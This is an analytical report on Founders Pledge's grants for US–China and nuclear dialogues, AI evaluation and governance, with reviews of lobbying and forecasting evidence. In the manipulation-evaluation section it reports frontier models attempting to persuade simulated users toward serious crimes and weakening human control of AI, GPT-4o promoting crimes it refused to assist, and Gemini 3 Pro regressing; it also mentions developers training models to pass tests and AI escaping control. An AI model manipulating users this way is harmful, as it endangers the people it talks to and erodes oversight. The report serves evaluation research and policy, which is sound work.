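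Martin (2022), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, studied another case in detail. Before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, Soviet scientists discussed the subject with Americans at the Pugwash conferences and took the arguments home. Martin concludes that they probably influenced Soviet policy, but thinks it equally likely that Soviet leaders would have accepted limits whether or not the scientists convinced them that missile defences were destabilising.

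A commenter objected that Martin had picked a famous success. She replied that she wanted to learn how much good the best dialogues can do, since a few large successes may account for most of the total benefit. That is a sensible reason to study Pugwash, but a funder also needs to know how rare such successes are. If one dialogue in ten does as well as Pugwash, the average dialogue does ten times as much good as if only one in a hundred does.

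The evidence from China is more recent and rests on fewer sources. In summer 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker told Ruhl that Chinese officials raised this fear in unofficial dialogues, that the message reached the Pentagon, and that American leaders then used an official phone line to reassure their counterparts. If this account is accurate, the dialogues carried a valuable warning, but Ruhl's only source for their role is this one anonymous interview.

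The Pacific Forum, a research institute, used a Founders Pledge grant to help restart US–China talks on nuclear strategy, where Chinese delegates said that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Ruhl warns against taking such assurances at face value.

Statistical evidence is scarce. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt compared attempts to mediate conflicts and found that official talks worked better than unofficial ones. Official talks with unofficial support worked best and were about 1.2 times as effective as official talks alone. Ruhl considers this weak evidence because organisers may choose disputes that are easier to settle.

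An example shows how that could produce the whole effect. Suppose mediators settle 80% of easy disputes and 40% of hard ones, and unofficial talks make no difference. If 50 of 100 disputes with both kinds of talks are easy, mediators settle 60. If 25 of 100 disputes with only official talks are easy, mediators settle 50. The first group's settlement rate is 1.2 times as high, even though the unofficial talks achieved nothing. Böhmelt also studied the mediation of conflicts, not efforts to slow a technology race, so his figure would be a poor guide to AI dialogues even without this problem.

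### What can go wrong

Participants in unofficial talks may lie. Exaggerating their country's progress in AI would be one of the most damaging lies, since it could push the other side to race harder. States can also use the talks to spread propaganda. During the Cold War, the KGB and the East German Stasi funded Western peace groups and placed agents in them. Clumsy unofficial talks can interfere with official ones, and governments may arrest participants on false charges of spying. Real spying is common too. One person told Ruhl that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. Ruhl thinks this can be useful when the aim is to reassure Beijing.

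To limit these dangers, Ruhl suggests that organisers warn participants beforehand, discuss with them afterwards what to believe, keep their governments informed and ask for evidence of any claim about capabilities. Organisers should also ban topics that could reveal dangerous knowledge, and funders should check whether organisers are good at spotting false claims. Some of these safeguards conflict, because the best evidence that an AI system is weak or safe might be technical details that participants are not allowed to discuss.

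Accurate information can also increase fear, and a country that learns through dialogue that its rival really is ahead may speed up its own AI development. Founders Pledge replies that governments already know AI is important and that a government without information tends to prepare for the worst case. This reply is convincing when the fear is exaggerated, as it was with the missile gap, but less so when the rival's lead is real.

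### The grants

Founders Pledge's largest early grants in this area went to research centres. In 2022, it provided $1.86 million to launch the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which studies advanced military technologies. Yang reports that in 2023 it committed $2.5 million to Averting Armageddon, a three-year project at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how to keep a limited nuclear war from escalating. Ruhl gives the amount as $2.4 million and notes that the project includes talks between American, Chinese and Russian experts.

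Ruhl also found that dialogue organisers rarely coordinate, which makes it harder to compare claims from different meetings or to notice when a state repeats a falsehood at several of them. In 2024, Founders Pledge and the US National Academy of Sciences designed the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, a twice-yearly forum, to address this. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* reports a $429,000 grant for the Conclave and a $300,000 grant, from the GCR Fund and other donors, for Carnegie to work with officials and AI companies on the dangers of US–China competition over AI.

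The GCR Fund made ten grants in 2025, worth $1,676,315 in total. The amounts below are rounded.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun | Nuclear war |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | A new dialogue between US, Chinese and Russian experts | Nuclear war |
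| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | A dialogue on AI governance with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | AI |
| INHR | $200,000 | US–China dialogues on advanced AI and on AI combined with biology | AI |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Help for the US government with technical decisions on AI and biosecurity | AI |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US–China dialogues on highly advanced AI | AI |
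| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | About 14 stories on AI and a journalist's salary for a year | AI |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control specialists about AI | AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefings for US officials on the results of US–China AI dialogues | AI |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Talks between nuclear experts from rival states | Nuclear war |

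About $990,000, or 59%, went to projects mainly about AI, and $690,000 to projects on nuclear war. Only three of the AI grants, worth $390,000, concerned talks between American and Chinese experts. One of those paid for planning, and another for spreading the results of existing talks.

The Inter Mediate grant came through the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Founders Pledge set up the Consortium in 2025 with Longview Philanthropy and two other funders because many nuclear projects cost more than one donor can provide. According to Founders Pledge, the Consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round and awarded a total of $5.44 million to 12 projects.

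Some of the AI grants could increase the rivalry that the programme hopes to reduce. The Center for a New American Security's dialogue includes the United States and three partners vital to making advanced chips, but not China. Its agenda includes export controls. In early 2024, the Berkeley lab presented evidence of how leading Chinese AI companies evade American controls on chips. Both projects could help governments enforce limits on dangerous AI. They could also persuade Beijing that such limits are meant to hold China back, which would make it harder for the Fund's other grantees to reach an understanding with Chinese experts.

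## Grants on AI safety and governance, and the evidence behind them

Founders Pledge also funds people who test AI systems and advise the governments that regulate them, because talks between rival states can't show whether a particular system is dangerous. It first made a broad case for this work in June 2024, when its researcher Tom Barnes finished a 140-page technical report and a shorter guide for donors. He announced both on the EA Forum in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

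### The 2024 guide for donors

Barnes expected highly capable general AI within a couple of decades, and possibly within a few years. He argued that AI companies had too little reason to be careful, because they would keep the profits while the rest of society bore much of the harm. Governments were supposed to correct this, but they lacked money and expertise, and large technology companies might shape regulation to suit themselves. According to Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, Barnes had worked on AI policy in the British government earlier that year, and his main conclusion was that governments were unprepared.

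The guide set four priorities, and Founders Pledge recommended one organisation for each:

- **Resilience**, such as contingency plans and reliable ways to shut down a dangerous system: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.
- **Government capacity:** the Institute for Law and AI.
- **Coordination between major players:** the Effective Institutions Project.
- **Technical safety research:** FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022.

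Coordination is the vaguest of these priorities. In *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, Founders Pledge gives some examples, such as introducing AI companies to safety researchers. The Effective Institutions Project also helped run a workshop for funders who planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024. If the workshop improved the use of even 1% of $200 million, it would have affected $2 million, but Founders Pledge does not estimate how much the funders changed their plans.

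A forum commenter objected to Barnes's argument about incentives. If AI could kill everyone, the commenter wrote, its developers would die too, so the harm would not fall only on others. A tax on AI might help if the problem were bad incentives, but the commenter thought the real problem was that nobody can predict what the wide use of AI will do, which calls for investigation.

This argument is only partly convincing, because a founder who stands to gain billions may accept a 1% chance of dying, but the same gamble endangers billions of people who would gain much less and have no say in it. Investigation is still useful on either view, and it received most of the money in Founders Pledge's next published round of AI grants.

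### Five grants in early 2026

The five grants that Sammy Martin described in mid-2026 totaled $1,164,600, including the $200,000 from the Founders Pledge community. Founders Pledge hoped to address two problems. Regulators had the authority to test advanced AI but lacked the means to do it well, and governments could easily dismantle the institutions that do the testing.

| Recipient | From the GCR Fund | From the community | Purpose |
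|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $400,000 | $100,000 | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office's contractors |
| Apart Research | $100,000 | $100,000 | A six-month task force on manipulation tests for the same office |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | – | A public dashboard for comparing test results |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | – | Polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
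| Future Matters | $301,600 | – | Coordination among about 130 organisations |

About 60% of the money went to tests of manipulation. Founders Pledge chose manipulation because the EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, was about to gain the power to enforce rules that cover it. The American and British testing institutes, by contrast, depended on companies' cooperation. Founders Pledge also noted that Google was the only major developer whose published safety framework treated manipulation as a capability to track.

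The AI Office was already buying outside help. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six parts, including one on harmful manipulation. FAR.AI won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) says it is also a subcontractor on the manipulation part, responsible for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

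The European Commission pays for this work, so the value of the grants depends on what extra money adds. Founders Pledge argues that it adds speed, because the groups needed funds before the enforcement deadline. That is plausible, since public contracts can be slow. But Founders Pledge doesn't estimate how much of the work would have gone ahead anyway. If half would have, the grants added only half as much as they appear to.

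Martin wrote before the EU's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so he could describe only what the grants were meant to produce. It is unclear whether FAR.AI and Apart delivered their tests in time. Regulators also have a reason to keep some tests secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them.

### What a manipulation evaluation measures

Founders Pledge justified the largest grant by citing FAR.AI's earlier work on Google's Gemini models. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether a model will try to talk someone into a harmful belief or act. It doesn't test whether the model would succeed, because researchers can't ethically try to turn real people into terrorists.

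The researchers instructed a model to persuade a user of a particular statement. They used 600 statements in six equal groups, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories, arguments for weakening human control of AI, and serious crimes. A second model played the user, whose initial belief in the statement was between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. After each message, a third model judged whether the persuader had tried to persuade, and another tool identified refusals. Conversations usually lasted three rounds, and the main results come from the first.

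Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade the user to commit the crimes in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in most cases. When the researchers then asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same crimes, it refused every time, although it had tried to persuade a user to commit them in 59 cases out of 100. Training can evidently teach a model to refuse to help with a crime without teaching it to refuse to promote one.

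Founders Pledge says Gemini showed this contrast, but Kowal and colleagues ran the comparison on GPT-4o. The contrast may well hold for Gemini too, since FAR.AI reports that leading models almost always refuse such direct requests.

The judgements look fairly reliable. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and their majority verdict matched the model's in 84% of cases. When the team tried different models as the judge and the simulated user, GPT-4o's rate on the crimes ranged from 56% to 74%.

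The larger limitation is that FAR.AI's test scores a clumsy argument and a skilful piece of emotional blackmail the same way. Google DeepMind (2026), by contrast, separates rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits their emotional and cognitive weaknesses. Because FAR.AI's test counts attempts regardless of kind or skill, it can show that a company's safeguards have failed, but a regulator needs other tests to estimate how many people a model could influence.

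### Gemini improved, then got worse

FAR.AI reported its findings to Google. In August 2025, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) announced that the rate of attempted persuasion on extreme topics was at least 50 percentage points lower in the newest version of Gemini 2.5 than in earlier versions. The research paper gives a fall of about 50 points in two categories, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors. Founders Pledge attributes the improvement to the disclosure. Google started work on the problem after hearing from FAR.AI, but Gemini's rates also varied between releases, so the disclosure may not explain the whole fall.

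The improvement did not last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the crimes at its low reasoning setting, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the high setting, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 25%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed close to zero at both settings, so developers can fix the problem.

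Google also reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to manipulate than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective at manipulation. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing a person's belief had roughly doubled in Google's tests, though there were too few data to tell whether the increase was real.

FAR.AI published these results in February 2026. Martin wrote his account months later but mentioned only the improvement, which makes FAR.AI's influence on Google look more lasting than it was. The reversal is also a good argument for the grant, because if a company can fix a fault and reintroduce it within a year, somebody has to test each new release.

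It also shows why the small EvalEval grant could be useful, because anyone who saw only the 90% or only the 25% figure would get a badly incomplete picture of the model. EvalEval, a coalition of about 400 members, has built a standard format for recording test results and conditions. The American government's testing centre has adopted the format, and Founders Pledge's $63,000 pays for a dashboard where officials can compare the results.

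### Protecting and coordinating institutions

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received a grant for public persuasion. Founders Pledge believes that political support for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, has weakened, and that rebuilding the institute would cost far more than defending it now. The think tank will run large polls, place stories in the press and coordinate the messages of sympathetic groups. Its newsroom had already placed coverage in The Times, the Financial Times and other outlets. The grant succeeds only if the institute survives in a stronger form than it would have without the grant, which is harder to measure than press coverage.

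Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit, runs standing groups in which organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity share information and plan responses. Martin gives the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. When it was released, dozens of organisations each worked out a response alone, which duplicated effort and produced contradictory statements.

The grant comes to about $2,300 for each of the 130 organisations. If a day of staff time costs $400, the grant pays for itself by saving each organisation about six days of work. That seems achievable, and other organisations have handed two international coordination groups to Future Matters because they couldn't keep them going. However, groups that plan together may also make the same mistakes. Some of the contradictory statements may have reflected real disagreement about what governments should do,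 and officials might benefit from hearing it.

### Can money improve government decisions?

Lerner had examined a version of this question before he joined Founders Pledge. His review, *Informational Lobbying: Theory and Effectiveness*, is dated 30 July 2020 on his forum account, Matt_Lerner. It examines whether informational lobbying, which means giving politicians and their staff facts and arguments in private, changes decisions in the US Congress. It excludes campaign donations, public campaigns and the lobbying of regulators.

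He spent about 100 hours on the review. Starting from a few searches and earlier literature reviews, he followed citations in both directions until he felt that he had found the main lines of research. He then attached a probability to each conclusion:

| Conclusion | Lerner's confidence |
|---|---|
| Informational lobbying can change policy | 85% |
| Rich interest groups are no more or less likely to succeed than poorer opponents | 80% |
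| A dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for one | 70% |
| Lobbying works better on issues the public isn't paying attention to | 65% |
| The balance of lobbying for and against a proposal affects the outcome | 60% |

He later withdrew the conclusions about rich groups and public attention after commenters challenged them. One commenter pointed out that rich groups may seem to win little in a four-year study because existing policy reflects their earlier victories.

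Some of the estimated effects are very large. A study of American cities by Goldstein and You used direct flights to Washington to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between cities. A 10% increase in lobbying spending led to an increase of about 10% in earmarks, sums that Congress assigns to particular projects. The average city spent $20,000 on lobbying and received $1 million in earmarks, so an extra $2,000 brought in about $100,000, a return of 50 to one. Lerner noted a weakness in this design, since direct flights might also make politicians more familiar with a city and more willing to fund it.

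He also found almost no published studies in which lobbying had no effect, which suggests that researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. He knew of no controlled experiments on lobbying. He therefore advised against using this research to estimate lobbying's effectiveness numerically. In a later review, Animal Ask, which advises animal welfare campaigners, cited Lerner's review among the evidence that lobbying often succeeds, but stressed how hard its effects are to measure.

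### The 2.5% estimate

Lerner nevertheless built a rough model of what altruistic lobbying might achieve. He gave each input a range that he was 95% sure contained the true value. Lobbying for a policy would cost between $20,000 and $10 million and raise its chance of adoption by 0 to 5 percentage points, with a midpoint of 2.5. The policy would save between one and 100 million years of healthy life. He also allowed a 10% chance that lobbyists had misjudged the policy and it did harm.

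The middle values are a cost of about $447,000 and a benefit of 10,000 years. A 2.5% chance of 10,000 years gives an expected benefit of 250 years, at roughly $1,800 per year of healthy life. Lerner's simulation gave a median of $879. The median is lower partly because harmful policies have a negative cost per year saved, so they rank below even the cheapest successes. Lerner noticed that, oddly, making harm less likely raised the median cost.

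A risk-neutral funder would instead divide the expected cost by the expected benefit. Under Lerner's assumptions, that gives about 13 cents per year of healthy life, thousands of times better than the median. Nearly all of the expected benefit comes from very rare policies that save far more than 100 million years of healthy life. The model therefore mostly reflects a guess about the best possible outcomes, and the lobbying studies provide no evidence about those.

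Lerner later wrote that the 2.5% figure was only illustrative and that he based it on "a rough sense of effect magnitude" from his reading. He also accepted a criticism from Stephen Clare, who went on to write Founders Pledge's report on great-power conflict. Clare suspected that lobbying has almost no chance of succeeding on some issues and a very good chance on others. If so, a single average is a poor estimate of any particular grant's chance of success.

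The review gives the 2026 grants only indirect support. It did not cover regulators such as the EU AI Office, or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's polling and press work in Britain. Its finding that opposing change is easier than achieving it favours the think tank, which is defending an existing institution. But Lerner warned that harmful proposals often provoke opposition without a donor's help.

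FAR.AI's grant fits better with a theory in the review called legislative subsidy. In this theory, lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, by doing research that the politicians' offices don't have the resources to do. FAR.AI likewise offers technical work to officials who already want to enforce the law, so the grant can succeed without changing anyone's mind.

### The forecasting debate

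Founders Pledge has also tried to improve official decisions by funding forecasting, in which people assign probabilities to future events and later check their accuracy. In 2026, Marcus Abramovitch criticized this kind of grant in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction site, so he stood to gain status if people valued forecasting.

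He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and could not point to clearly better decisions as a result, whereas animal charities could point to hens freed from cages and malaria charities to lives saved. He argued that a funder who makes risky bets in the hope of a few large successes must stop when the successes don't come. He suspected that the funding continued because forecasting is an enjoyable game that had become part of the movement's culture.

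The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed important decisions, but that many details were confidential. He thought it fairer to compare forecasting with think tanks, whose benefits are also hard to trace. Another commenter answered that influencing a decision isn't enough, because the influence could be bad.

Lerner, who stressed that his views were personal, agreed with Abramovitch that forecasting's status among effective altruists was higher than the evidence justified. But he wasn't sure that they had spent too much on it, and he thought it far too early to judge the results. He distinguished four kinds of grant: making forecasts more accurate, spreading the practice through new platforms, building forecasting into influential institutions, and supporting forecasters whose work is useful to everyone.

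He doubted that spending more to make forecasts more accurate was worthwhile, because he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. This argument is persuasive for probabilities near the middle of the scale, but less so for rare disasters. The same two-point rise from 1% to 3% triples the expected loss and could justify a much larger effort at prevention.

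Lerner thought the best reason to fund forecasting was to create institutions that reason well. He had investigated a large Founders Pledge grant that started a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone he interviewed treated the forecasts as a by-product and thought the real benefit was that staff had to ask precise questions, expose their disagreements and break their arguments into parts.

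That is a sensible theory, but better reasoning is harder to check than a forecast, which eventually proves right or wrong. People can believe their reasoning has improved when it hasn't. A funder could test the idea by training some teams in forecasting and others in a different method of structured analysis, then asking outside experts to judge their advice without knowing which team wrote it.

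### Lerner's own remarks on AI

Lerner has said little in public about AI itself. In his forum question about using fault trees to assess extinction risk from AI, he also mentioned event trees, which trace a disaster forward from its first step. For example, if there is a 20% chance that someone builds a dangerous system, a 10% chance that it then escapes control, and a 50% chance that people then fail to recover, the overall risk is 1%. If the chance of escape could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the overall risk ranges from 0.1% to 3%. An event tree can't supply the missing probabilities, but it can show which of them most needs research.

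In another discussion, he criticised 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, for narrowing its podcast to AI. He called AI "critically important" but admitted that he didn't much enjoy hearing about it. He now listened less and shared fewer episodes with friends outside effective altruism, most of whom were tired of the subject. He thought the podcast could do the most good by reaching people who have power but don't specialise in AI. Someone might subscribe after a three-hour episode on vaccines and learn about AI later, but would probably never start with a podcast only about AI.

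His evidence was his own experience, and audience figures could prove him wrong. A specialist podcast might also do more good with a small audience if its listeners include the people who write AI policy.
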